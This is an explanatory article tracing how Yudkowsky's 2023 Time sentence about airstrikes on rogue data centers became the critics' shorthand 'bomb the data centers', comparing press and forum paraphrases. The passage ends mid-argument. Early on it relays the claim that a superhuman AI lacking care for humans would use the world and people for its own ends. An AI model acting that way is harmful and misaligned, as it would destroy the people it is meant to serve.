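# The "bomb the data centers" shorthand in criticism of AI safety

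## What the 2023 Time essay said and what its author added

"Bomb the data centers" is a phrase that critics of AI safety use to sum up what the field, or some people in it, would do to stop AI development. AI safety is a loose name for research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm. The phrase goes back to a sentence in "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", an opinion piece by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that Time published on 29 March 2023. The sentence ends "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics coined the shorter phrase, which does not appear in the essay, and have since used it against Yudkowsky, his 2025 book and AI safety as a whole, most recently in the arguments that followed the April 2026 attacks on the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

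Yudkowsky has warned for more than two decades that powerful AI systems will probably kill everyone. A profile in TIME (2023) counts him among the founders of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their creators want. He founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and the community blog LessWrong in 2009. For most of its history, MIRI put technical research ahead of policy. In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that its mission was now "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. He no longer thought anyone would learn to build such systems safely in time, so he began trying to persuade people not to build them at all, and the Time essay was part of that effort.

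### The open letter he did not sign

The essay responded to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March, but the press and Yudkowsky both treated it as new on the 29th. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A training run is the long computation that produces such a model, in which thousands of chips process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that a run's total computation is a good proxy for the resulting system's power, so a pause could apply to every run above some threshold.

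The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, though Fortune (2023) pointed out that they did not explain how anyone would verify it. They wanted governments to track large pools of computing power, and to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to pause. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field, had signed it, as had Elon Musk. Nate Soares, the executive director of MIRI and later Yudkowsky's co-author, had also signed, so Yudkowsky's refusal was not his institute's position.

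He called the letter better than nothing and said he respected the people who had signed it, but he did not sign because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He thought the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He argued that nobody knows how to make such a system care about human beings, and that without that care it would use the world, people included, for other ends, even if it hated no one.

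He also argued that six months was too short. More than sixty years had passed between the first serious work on artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. Researchers in other fields can learn from their failures, but he argued that the first serious failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to learn from it. OpenAI said it intended to have a future AI do the alignment work, and in his judgment DeepMind, the other leading laboratory, had no plan at all. He wrote that he would support a six-month moratorium if there were a plan that needed only six months.

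The Future of Life Institute could answer the worry that rivals would catch up by saying that six months is too short for that. Anyone who wants a halt with no end date, which could last several decades, can't give that answer and has to say what happens when some country carries on. Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes is his attempt to do so.

### The policy paragraph

Yudkowsky set out the policy as a list of what "would actually need to be done", and the airstrike comes last in it.

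Yudkowsky first called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He ruled out exceptions because, if the policy began in the United States, the Chinese government would have to see that the Americans were not using the halt to get ahead. He considered one exception, for AIs trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and not to the level where they talk or plan. In the same sentence, he said he would drop it at once if it complicated matters.

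Yudkowsky also asked for the shutdown of all large GPU clusters. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, and AI developers use GPUs to train their models. A GPU cluster is a large group of these chips working together, usually in a data center. Shutting the clusters down goes further than banning new training runs, because it affects hardware that companies were already running. This is also the part of the plan that would fall on American companies, and the government would enforce it through ordinary law, without the air force.

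He then proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, to be lowered over the years because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer calculations. If a new algorithm needs half as many, a fixed limit would allow a system that previously required twice the limit. The ceiling therefore has to fall roughly as fast as the methods improve.

He then called for immediate multinational agreements to keep the prohibited work from moving abroad. He also called for tracking every GPU sold, presumably so that the countries in the agreements would know who was gathering large numbers of chips.

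The airstrike sentence comes only after that, and it is conditional. It applies if intelligence services report that "a country outside the agreement" is building a GPU cluster. In that case, Yudkowsky wrote, "be less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

Anyone who paraphrases this has six things to get right.

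- Who acts. The verbs are imperatives with no subject, but the context leaves only states, and in particular the states that have joined the agreement.
- Against whom. The target is a data center in a country that has not joined, a non-signatory.
- On what condition. The agreement has to exist, and intelligence services have to report that a cluster is going up. Yudkowsky wrote "a GPU cluster" here without a size, but earlier in the same paragraph he had specified the large ones on which companies build the most powerful AIs. A university's machine room is not what he had in mind.
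- By what means. An airstrike. He did not mention warnings, talks or sanctions beforehand, and he did not rule them out.
- For what purpose. To keep the moratorium from failing.
- At what accepted risk. War between states.

He went much further on that last item in the essay's next paragraph. He wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing human extinction by AI takes priority over preventing "a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

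A day after the essay's publication, a reporter at a White House press briefing, whom The Independent identified as Peter Doocy, read out its line that "literally everyone on Earth will die". The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter and a reply about a "comprehensive process", but no discussion of airstrikes.

### The addendum of 30 March

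Yudkowsky added two notes on Twitter, on 30 and 31 March. People who reposted the essay on forums, partly because Time's page was behind a paywall in some countries, placed the notes below the original text. Someone who read only the piece in Time would not have seen the distinction between lawful and unlawful force, the denial that he meant nuclear strikes, or the historical precedent, which all come from the notes.

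In the first note, Yudkowsky responded to readers, libertarians in particular, who had quoted the essay as a call for violence. He replied that anyone who proposes any law is calling for force in the same sense, since people who defy a law go to jail and people who try to escape from jail get shot. He added that anyone who wants an effective treaty may have to accept sanctions that starve families, or a war. He credited two writers with teaching him to say such things openly. George Orwell thought that brutal governments win support by hiding the bodies behind vague phrases, and the science-fiction novelist Robert Heinlein thought it undignified for citizens to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who bear arms for them. Yudkowsky complained that his critics had punished him for being frank about the harm that enforcing a treaty could cause, and he invited them to argue that the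 treaty was not worth it.

He then distinguished lawful from unlawful force, a distinction his defenders have relied on ever since. He thinks zoning rules that let residents block new housing are wrong, and he grants that force ultimately stands behind them, but he does not endorse shooting the city councilor who enforces them. He allowed that some lawful force is bad, and that one can make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who unlawfully took up arms against slavery. His claim is that, in ordinary speech, people who say they oppose violence do not usually mean that they want to abolish taxation or the police.

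Readers objected that a person shot by police is just as dead, which is true and which Yudkowsky had said himself. A better objection is that police officers and tax collectors enforce a law that binds the person they confront, while a country outside the agreement has accepted no such law. Yudkowsky treated the ban as binding on states that had never agreed to it when he wrote of the moratorium "being violated" by such a country. The pilots would be acting on their government's orders, so the strike would be lawful in the sense that separates a soldier from a vigilante, but he did not argue that international law would permit it. The distinction between state force and private violence is strong evidence that the essay does not invite private attacks, but it gives much weaker support for the strike itself.

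In this note, Yudkowsky said that threatening force and never having to use it is not very different, morally, from using it, though he thought Orwell would disagree and had a point. His view weakens a defense that others might make for him, which is that "be willing to" expresses readiness and falls short of a call to bomb anything.

### The addendum of 31 March

In the second note, Yudkowsky rejected the charge that he had proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign. He wrote that if a non-signatory is building a data center that might kill everyone on Earth, other states should be willing to destroy it preemptively, even if that country has nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate with them. The phrase "risk of nuclear exchange" referred to the risk that the other country would use its nuclear weapons. He thought the taboo against using nuclear weapons first still made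 sense, and he saw no reason to hit a data center with anything but conventional weapons.

The Time essay supports Yudkowsky on the main point, since nothing in it asks anyone to launch a nuclear weapon. Even a hostile commenter in a forum thread on the essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, described it as a call for governments to commit to preemptive military strikes, including against nuclear powers, which is close to what Yudkowsky says he meant. But he was selective when he quoted its sentence about nuclear exchange to show that the meaning was plain. He put an ellipsis in place of the clause that ranks preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. That clause doesn't call for a first strike either, but it is the harder half of the sentence to accept, and readers alarmed by it had not necessarily been "lied-to" about the essay, as he suggested they had.

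Yudkowsky also gave deterrence as a reason for saying all this in public. He imagined that Britain, the United States and China believe large training runs could annihilate their populations, while Russia starts building a large GPU cluster and threatens a nuclear response to any attack on it. If Russia expects the allies to back down but they intend to strike, the two sides end up in a war that Russia could have avoided. He concluded that the allies should announce well in advance what they will do, and noted that this would hold even if they were mistaken about the danger from AI. It is therefore a good argument for a government to be open about the policy once it has settled on it, but not a reason to adopt the policy.

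Critics pointed out that most international agreements, including those on nuclear non-proliferation, bind only their signatories. Yudkowsky conceded this and agreed that an alliance declaring its intent to strike a non-signatory would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, Iraq's unfinished nuclear reactor, and argued that without it Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Osirak fits part of the proposal, since a state used conventional bombs on a single facility because of what the facility might later make possible. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case offers no guidance on striking a nuclear power. Israel also struck only once and acted alone, whereas the proposal involves a standing alliance.

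Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt any of this. In Time he had already written that if policy changed this way, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened. In the note he wrote more bluntly, "I expect that we all die." He called the proposal a horrible last resort and said he had spent twenty years trying to create other options, but he defended its logic. He considered it impossible to get every country to sign voluntarily, but extraordinary and still possible to form a coalition ready to strike a non-signatory's data center and risk retaliation. He reasoned that without the airstrike, a single country that stayed out, Russia in his example, could undo the plan.

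## From the sentence to the phrase: what was dropped and what was added

A shorter version of the airstrike sentence can be tested against the six things a paraphrase has to get right, from who acts to the risk they accept. A headline has room for only two or three of them, so an omission is a distortion only when readers are likely to fill the gap with something Yudkowsky did not mean. If the actor or the condition is missing, they may picture an individual with a bomb or a raid on a local data center.

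### How the press reported the essay

The trade publication Data Center Dynamics quoted the airstrike sentence in its headline and said in its first line that Yudkowsky thinks "we should be prepared to blow up rogue data centers". AI Magazine's *Rogue data centres may need to be destroyed* opens with "We may have to bomb rogue data centres to save humanity." The technology site Futurism ran the headline "Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers to Stop Rise of AI", and the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, reposted the article under the same headline. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* came with a photograph of the fireball from the first nuclear test.

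The table sets each outlet's opening against the article below it.

| | Who acts | Against whom | On what condition | By what means | For what purpose | At what accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Dynamics, headline and first line | "we" | "rogue" data centers | missing | airstrike | missing, though the first line mentions a cap on computing power | missing |
| Data Center Dynamics, article | states, through the quoted agreements | a country outside the agreement | intelligence reports a GPU cluster | airstrike | to protect the moratorium | war between states, with no mention of nuclear retaliation |
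| AI Magazine, headline and first line | "we" | "rogue" data centers | missing | bombing | "to save humanity" | missing |
| AI Magazine, article | unclear | "rogue" data centers, undefined | "if necessary" | airstrike | to protect the moratorium, and to destroy a dangerous AI | war between states |
| Futurism, headline | missing | data centers in general | missing | bombing | to stop the rise of AI | missing |
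| Futurism, article | states, by implication | a country outside an unexplained agreement | intelligence reports a GPU cluster | airstrike, and "any means necessary" | to shut AI down | war between states |
| Vice, headline | missing | missing | missing | nuclear war | to prevent advanced AI | nuclear war |
| Vice, article | the countries of the world, then the US and China | a country outside the agreement, in the quotation | as in the essay, in the quotation | airstrike, and threats of nuclear attack | to prevent advanced AI | "some risk" in the quotation, a full nuclear exchange in the commentary |

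Every article is more accurate than its headline, which matters because many people read only the headline. The gap is smallest at Data Center Dynamics, which quoted almost the whole policy paragraph, including the agreements, the country outside them and the intelligence report. It left out only the passage on nuclear exchange.

The writer at AI Magazine paraphrased the same paragraph and kept the multinational agreements and the airstrikes, but dropped the condition that the target is a country outside the agreement. Without that condition "rogue" has no meaning, and the writer seems to have supplied one by explaining that data centers act as "digital neurological cortices" for AI, so destroying an AI would mean obliterating the data centers that power it. The strike now kills a system already running instead of preventing a dangerous one, and Yudkowsky thinks that by then it would be too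 late. The two trade articles share an identical sentence about OpenAI's plan to solve alignment with the help of another AI, so one writer probably worked from the other's text. It seems likely that AI Magazine came second, in which case its writer was paraphrasing the other article's report, and the condition was lost at that step.

Futurism's writer quoted the airstrike sentence, including the words "a country outside the agreement". But the long quotation before it ends just before the line in which Yudkowsky asks for multinational agreements, so readers aren't told what "the agreement" is. The writer fills the gap by saying there should be "hell to pay" for anyone who violates the future sanctions, which treats a country that never joined the agreement as a violator. The phrase "by any means necessary" is also the writer's own. In a later article about a Bloomberg interview, Futurism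 repeated the headline's claim as a biographical detail, introducing Yudkowsky as someone who "has previously called for bombing machine learning data centers".

Vice is the strangest of the four because its writer printed both contested passages almost in full and then contradicted them. Yudkowsky asked nuclear powers to be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange". The article's opening paragraphs turn this into a call to "threaten to nuke countries" that continue their research, and a later passage claims he wants the great powers not to stop short of a full nuclear exchange. The writer reasoned that the United States and China, as the countries racing to build AI, were the most likely to strike each other's data centers. The writer argued that such a strike would start a war, since the Pentagon had already shot down a Chinese balloon and was unlikely to tolerate the bombing of San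 Antonio. Because a nuclear war could kill billions, the writer concluded that Yudkowsky was willing to kill billions.

The middle of that argument is a serious objection to the policy, but the article presents the writer's forecast of where the policy would lead as something Yudkowsky asked for. It also replaces the coalition with two rivals, although the essay has China and the United States stopping together. The headline is better supported than the opening paragraphs, since Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, but it replaces extinction with "developing advanced AI". Yudkowsky thinks developing advanced AI leads to extinction, but the article describes current systems as having no mind to speak of, so its readers would think he prefers nuclear war to a better chatbot.

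### Faithful paraphrases, omissions and added claims

A faithful paraphrase can leave things out, as long as what remains doesn't mislead. Few people in the press managed one without quoting at length. A commenter on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, did it in a sentence, explaining that the article calls on governments to adopt clear policies that could involve preemptive strikes in certain circumstances, and doesn't call for any specific strike now. The commenter was correcting a hostile summary by another user, who edited it but remained hostile.

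Writers drop parts of the sentence far more often than they add to it. They leave out the treaty, the condition or the states that would act, and Futurism's headline leaves out all three. So does the shorthand, which Mike Solana used in the title of an issue of his newsletter Pirate Wires, *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*.

The shorthand also makes the claim stronger by dropping its condition. "Bomb the data centers" implies airstrikes with or without a treaty, whereas Yudkowsky proposed them only if a coalition had banned large training runs and a country outside it started building a data center. No such ban exists, so his proposal has never applied to a real data center. Readers who see only the shorthand can reasonably take it as a call to act now, even though whoever wrote it may have meant only to abbreviate.

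Added claims have no source in the essay. The claim about a nuclear first strike reached the press, through Vice, but the claim about private sabotage did not. None of the four articles suggests that individuals should attack anything, though "militantly" and "by any means necessary" in Futurism come closest. The word "airstrike" probably helped prevent that reading, because private citizens do not have air forces, whereas they could carry out a "bombing".

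Some of the additions come from careless reading. A LessWrong user who reposted Yudkowsky's second addendum doubted that the intended reading was as obvious as Yudkowsky claimed, because some people on the site had apparently read quickly and taken it to mean nuclear strikes without anyone misleading them. "Nuclear exchange" does not specify who launches first, and a hurried reader who has just read about an airstrike will tend to assume the same side does.

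### The dispute on LessWrong and the EA Forum

jacquesthibs (2023) opened the EA Forum's thread late on 29 March by quoting the policy paragraph and the passage on nuclear exchange. Nobody there had to rely on a headline, and they still argued over which summary would mislead people more.

One LessWrong user worried about people saying that Yudkowsky had "advocated violence", and about others hearing "unilaterally bomb data centers" rather than a proposal to build an international coalition that enforces a treaty, much as states treat nuclear and biological weapons. The user argued that a call for states to be willing to use force is quite different from a call for violence, and that people who knew better should not help spread the simple message, because simple messages travel faster than nuanced ones. Yet the same user agreed that nobody should be oblivious to the proposal's "willingness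 to use nuclear weapons". Yudkowsky had asked for willingness to face nuclear weapons, not to use them, so even a defender trying to keep the wording straight had added a claim.

The user's opponent replied that states rarely start wars over breaches of arms treaties. Bombing another country's data center would be "a significant breach of sovereignty almost without precedent", and people should judge it as a call for preemptive war, very differently from a proposal for an ordinary federal law. The first user conceded that invasions over nuclear and biological weapons are rare, but argued that one need not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty to think AI deserves the same treatment. The user thought that even the most optimistic people who understood the arguments put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at around 10%, then lowered that figure to 5% after learning of a more optimistic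 estimate. Another reader added that one more nuclear-armed state poses far less than a 10% risk of extinction, yet governments have long kept airstrikes on enrichment plants as an option.

The opponent also put the risk over the century above 10%, but put the risk from any individual system trained in the next five years below 1%. An airstrike destroys one cluster, so if the danger is spread over many systems and many decades, each strike removes very little of it and still risks starting a war. The opponent did not believe that bombing clusters abroad would do much for safety, and so did not accept that the size of the overall risk settled the matter. Yudkowsky thinks a single powerful system would kill everyone, so he considers one cluster reason enough for a strike.

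On the EA Forum, a supporter of the policy used a softer phrase, "international treaties with teeth". Another user objected that Yudkowsky was proposing attacks on any country that builds AI above a certain level, whether or not it signs a treaty, which is "not a treaty enforcement mechanism". The user said Yudkowsky was proposing war, and thought the abstract phrase "with teeth" obscured this.

Defenders of the phrase "treaties with teeth" had two replies. One of them thought that a country that stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and then flagrantly disregarded it could expect retaliation from the signatories, possibly including military force. The other reply was that a strike would come only after diplomacy and economic sanctions, by which time most smaller countries would have given in. Both are plausible guesses about how governments would behave, but Yudkowsky's essay includes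 neither the comparison nor the sequence of steps. The replies therefore show that the policy could be milder than it sounds, but they don't show that "treaties with teeth" is a good description of what he wrote.

The precedents did not settle the question either. One commenter added Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected nuclear site in Syria to the Osirak example, and noted that neither strike led to a war. Another answered that neither target belonged to a nuclear power, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia despite what its government had done. One reader knew of no treaty that authorizes force against a non-signatory unless the non-signatory attacks first, as in a defense pact like NATO. This reader thought Israel was right to destroy the Iraqi reactor, but pointed out that the strike was illegal under international law and that no treaty had authorized it.

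One LessWrong commenter asked whether supporters of the plan would back bombing an American data center if China and Russia accepted the plan and the United States refused. Under the terms of Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence, the answer is yes, because he exempted no country. An American who finds "enforcing a treaty" a natural description of a strike on Russia may find it less natural for a strike on the United States under a treaty Congress has rejected.

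The fear that people would hear "unilaterally bomb data centers" was correct, and Futurism's headline came close to that version. Someone who hears it gets the means roughly right but is wrong about who acts and when. "Treaties with teeth" also misleads. It correctly suggests that states act to defend an agreement, but such treaties normally punish members who cheat. The hearer will therefore miss that the target is a country outside the agreement, which is the part of the proposal Yudkowsky himself called extraordinary, and will learn nothing about airstrikes or nuclear retaliation. An accurate summary takes about forty words: he wants states to ban large AI training runs worldwide and to enforce the ban even on countries that refuse to join, if necessary by bombing a data center there, at some risk of nuclear retaliation.

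Some in the same circle thought the wording was a mistake however people interpreted it, because they expected the essay to alienate readers and damage AI safety's credibility. A sympathetic commentator on LessWrong would have asked for the same international ban without the two most-quoted sentences, though this would have been less stark. On the EA Forum, a commenter showed the essay to four friends with no connection to effective altruism or AI. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but deferred to the experts and concluded that development should slow drastically. Another found the piece overwrought but still wanted safeguards. This is thin evidence, but it seems that people who read the whole essay could come away thinking about the moratorium rather than the bombs.

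### How defenders explained the wording in 2026

Yudkowsky explained his wording again in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), after someone had tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home. He recalled that Time had given him one day to write the 2023 essay, but that he had thought he was being careful with the airstrike sentence. He argued that even out of context, the sentence makes clear that he meant state force protecting a ban already in place, not "some guy with a truck bomb" who attacks one data center while all the others keep running.

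The 2023 coverage supports him on the truck bomb. It supports him less on the rest, because a reader who sees only the last few words has to infer the ban from "rogue", which AI Magazine's readers could easily have taken to mean a data center with a rogue AI inside it.

Yudkowsky said he mentioned an airstrike because some treaties exist only on paper and this one had to be enforced. He also expected that if he had left enforcement out, the same critics would have called him too naive to realize that somebody might have to enforce "his pretty treaty". He repeated the argument about deterrence from the addenda, with North Korea in place of Russia. If North Korea, with its roughly fifty nuclear bombs, stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, he argued, diplomats should tell it to shut the data center down or lose it to conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would respond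 with a nuclear attack, since that would not end well for it.

The example is milder than Yudkowsky's 2023 sentence because diplomacy comes first and force follows only if it fails, a step he had not mentioned in Time. It is also more specific, because the target is an unmonitored data center full of stolen chips instead of "a GPU cluster". Critics who quote the 2023 sentence don't have to read the later version into it, but those who want to know what he advocates now should use the later one.

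He also changed the basis of his distinction between lawful force and violence, which in 2023 had rested mostly on the law and ordinary usage. Now he defined violence in the ordinary sense as force that people cannot predict or avoid and that may come from anywhere, and he described lawful force as "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". This helps his argument about a country that never signed, because its government has not consented to the ban but can learn the rule and escape the airstrike by not building. The new definition doesn't show that the coalition has any right to impose the rule. Yudkowsky grants this when he says that predictable force can still be terribly unjust, and gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest.

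His harshest charge is that some accelerationists, people who think AI development should go faster, have fabricated quotations. He says he never used the words "bombing datacenters" or "nuking datacenters". When he objects, they tell him the difference isn't important, and he replies that if it was worth lying about, it must be important. He is right that he used neither phrase, so anyone who prints one in quotation marks as his has made up the quotation. As a paraphrase, though, "bombing data centers" only leaves out part of what he said, which people do for many reasons, such as fitting a headline. His case is much stronger against "nuking", which adds a claim he didn't make.

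Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at about 50%, offered the fullest defense of the Time essay by anyone other than Yudkowsky. He invited critics to debate him on whether the essay was a call for violence, and the AI engineer John Alioto accepted. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* (2026), Shapira compared the proposal to a tree of possibilities. In most branches, the major AI powers sign the treaty, nobody dares build, and no one gets hurt. In one branch, somebody builds anyway and force follows. He thinks critics who describe the whole proposal as a call for violence mistake the airstrike, which is a means of enforcing the treaty, for the main proposal, which is the treaty itself.

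Alioto objected that a country cannot break a treaty it never signed. If France stayed out, he said, other states could bomb Paris over a building full of graphics chips that might only be streaming video games. He was right that the essay makes no exception for allies, civilians or countries that decline to join, though Yudkowsky did specify large clusters earlier in the paragraph. But Alioto added the claim that one signatory would decide "unilaterally". Yudkowsky did not specify how the members would reach a decision.

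Shapira conceded that if only the United States and China signed the treaty and then bombed data centers in France or Russia, he would "somewhat agree" that this was lawless, because they would have denied other powers the say that the international order gives them. He also accepted as "totally valid" the criticism that Yudkowsky should have specified that many countries must join. Shapira's own version, in which states punish a violator of a treaty adopted by democratic international vote, is easier to defend than the essay's proposal but differs from it. Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that the plan could not depend on everyone signing.

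Shapira then asked Alioto to suppose Yudkowsky had written that states should be willing to use "sufficient enforcement" against a rogue data center. Alioto said he would have agreed with that, and would have pictured responses ranging from a phone call to sanctions to military intervention. He objected to the explicit reference to violence and to the lack of any collective decision. For Alioto, then, much of the offense lay in the word "airstrike", and he would accept a phrase that covers the same act. Yudkowsky complained about exactly that preference in his first addendum. Shapira also had a practical reason for being explicit. Lawmakers might agree to "enforcement" and set a fine of a billion dollars a year, and some country might pay it and keep training.

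Shapira said he had once thought that people who led with the airstrike were acting in bad faith. He now believed they were reacting honestly to what they saw as an enormous difference between "airstrike" and "sufficient enforcement." His account is more charitable than Yudkowsky's, and it fits Alioto, who said repeatedly that neither Yudkowsky nor Shapira was to blame for anyone's crimes.

In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, a July 2026 interview with the podcaster Peter Clarke, Shapira was still listing among his topics how Yudkowsky's airstrike claim "gets mischaracterized". The interview also helps explain how someone can accept the risk at the end of the airstrike sentence without taking nuclear war lightly. Shapira calls himself a "nuclear doomer", puts the chance that nuclear war throws humanity back to the Stone Age at 1% a year, and thinks people underrate that risk. But he puts the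 chance of a runaway leap in AI ability within the next year or two at 10%. The LessWrong user who objected to calling the strike treaty enforcement had put the danger from any single system trained in the next five years at under 1%.

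## Use by accelerationists and techno-optimists

Writers who want AI development to continue or speed up were using the shorthand in print within a week of the Time essay. They wrote little about whether states should enforce a treaty by force. Mostly they used the phrase as evidence that people who fear AI are insincere, dangerous or members of a cult, and they thought others could therefore discount those people's warnings about extinction.

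### Solana's two newsletters

Mike Solana published "Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)" in Pirate Wires on the Tuesday after the essay appeared. The parenthetical mocks the industry leaders who, Solana complained, had mostly let a call for violence pass because fear of AI had become a way to look intelligent. He wrote that when Yudkowsky's fans say everyone is going to die, they mostly mean that they are among the smart people who understand. The title presents the proposal to these people in its crudest form.

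Solana had read the essay and quoted its sentence on nuclear exchange in full, but his own three-point summary is less careful. The first two points are the moratorium and the shutdown of large GPU clusters, and the third is "Track GPUs sold, and airstrike any country that attempts to build new GPU clusters", including nuclear powers. He left out the multinational agreements, so a reader can't tell which states would act or that the strike would be against a country that refused to join. He also changed the target from a data center to a country. Like Vice, he replaced the risk of extinction with something trivial, describing the essay's position as a preference for a higher risk of nuclear war over the release of "OpenAI's latest chatbot".

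Solana's main argument concerns sincerity. He is pro-choice but thinks abortion is wrong, and he wrote that he never believed the people who call it murder, except for the few who plant pipe bombs at clinics. He asked why the others wouldn't plant bombs too if a factory down the block were killing newborn babies. He applied the same reasoning to Yudkowsky, who records podcasts and, Solana was fairly sure, did not plan to arm himself against the engineers down the street.

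That inference holds only if a sincere believer would expect a private attack to help and would think it permissible. Yudkowsky rejects both assumptions. Someone who thinks only a worldwide ban can prevent extinction gains nothing by bombing one building, and people with strong beliefs also hold back because they think murder is wrong or would ruin their cause. Solana's test would count only the bombers as sincere, which is an odd standard given that Solana's last line warned these people that they were going to get someone killed.

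Solana's warning is the better argument. He did not expect violence from Yudkowsky, but he thought many unstable people were looking for a reason to commit it. Yudkowsky's distinction between states and individuals does not protect against readers who ignore it. But Solana's title leaves the distinction out, which makes the misreading he feared more likely.

He also wrote that the only violence in the scenario that wasn't speculative was the violence Yudkowsky had proposed. The airstrike was hypothetical too, since it required a ban that no government had adopted and a country that defied it. Elsewhere he agreed that nobody could predict what a sufficiently intelligent machine would do, and that building something incomprehensible is dangerous. He thought real evidence of an impending apocalypse was missing, but if someone showed it to him, he would be willing to say "okay, maybe bomb the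 nerds."

Later that week, in *Robots are Racist*, Solana turned to Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who studies the social harms of AI. He described the Time essay in passing as holding that any acceptable future must include "the legal bombing of 'rogue data centers.'" The word "legal" brings this closer to Yudkowsky's idea of lawful force than anything in the first newsletter. But Yudkowsky asked states to be willing to strike, which would not require any bombing if every country stopped large training runs.

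Further down, Solana turned the shorthand into a nickname, Eliezer "bomb the data centers" Yudkowsky, while defending him. Gebru had listed Yudkowsky among the men driving the race to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most of what people can do. Solana thought this absurd, because Yudkowsky is the best-known person in technology who wants to stop that race. He even credited Yudkowsky with writing about the risk more cogently, and for longer, than almost anyone else. Within days of coining his title, Solana could expect readers to recognize Yudkowsky by the phrase, without any explanation of the treaty or the country outside it.

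### Andreessen's argument

In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). He sorted those who want restrictions on AI into "Baptists", who sincerely believe that a new law will prevent a disaster, and "Bootleggers", who expect to make money from it. Economists took these labels from the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. Andreessen counted people who fear extinction among the Baptists, and wrote that some of them wanted to ban AI development or even to resort to "military airstrikes on datacenters and nuclear war."

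He linked to the Time essay as his source for the airstrikes. For nuclear war, he linked to a blog post whose title accuses "lunatics" of being willing to risk one, though he had written of the war itself and not the risk. For the ban, he appears to have linked to a New York Times report from 29 March, when the press was covering the open letter, whose signatories had asked only for a pause.

Because the position was so extreme and its holders were "already calling for physical violence", Andreessen said he would question their motives, which he would not normally do. He argued that some people who build AI exaggerate its dangers to claim credit for its importance, that others are Bootleggers in disguise, whom universities or activist groups pay to be "doomers", and that AI risk "has developed into a cult". He cited the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, and wrote that cults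 have trouble stopping short of violence and death.

To show the resemblance, Andreessen copied Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief that a coming upheaval will transform society, and inserted his own comments in brackets. Where the description says that believers think only dramatic events can change the world, his examples are "AI bans, airstrikes on datacenters, nuclear strikes on unregulated AI". Vice had earlier added the same claim about nuclear strikes, and Yudkowsky had denied it more than two months before Andreessen published. Andreessen presented the claim as his own comment, so it isn't one of the fabricated quotations that Yudkowsky complained about in 2026, but it gives readers the same false information.

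The table applies the six-part check to Solana's and Andreessen's versions.

| | Who acts | Against whom | On what condition | By what means | For what purpose | At what accepted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana, title | missing | data centers in general | missing | bombing | missing | missing |
| Solana, third point of his summary | missing | any country, nuclear powers included | it tries to build new GPU clusters | airstrike | to avert a "cataclysm" | nuclear war, in the next line |
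| Solana, "legal bombing" | states, implied by "legal" | "rogue data centers" | missing | bombing | an "acceptable future" | nuclear war |
| Andreessen, on the Baptists | armed forces, implied by "military" | data centers in general | missing | airstrikes and nuclear war | to prevent "potential existential risk" | nuclear war, presented as one of the measures |
| Andreessen, on millenarianism | missing | data centers and "unregulated AI" | hinted at in "unregulated" | airstrikes and nuclear strikes | to "prevent AI" | missing |

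Andreessen begins with military airstrikes, which only governments can carry out, and ends with groups whose own members did the killing. This probably leads his audience to picture Yudkowsky's readers as the ones likely to turn violent, although Andreessen had cited only a proposal for state action. Solana's reference to clinic bombers has the same effect.

The religious comparison is also weaker than it looks. In a millenarian movement, the faithful survive the upheaval and enter a purified world, whereas Yudkowsky said he expected everyone to die, including himself. Andreessen seems to have noticed this problem, because he changed the reward to being "at least acknowledged to have been correct all along". It is also ordinary for governments to try to ban a dangerous technology, as they have with biological weapons.

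Alan Jacobs, a humanities scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, objected that it presents Yudkowsky as a typical critic of AI, when Yudkowsky is about as far out as those critics get. Jacobs sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he thought that Andreessen had promised to consider the critics' arguments on their merits and then called the critics names.

### Does the remedy refute the danger?

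Andreessen's use of the airstrikes can be written out as an argument:

1. People who believe in the risk of extinction hold that society must take extreme precautions, because nobody can rule out a catastrophe.
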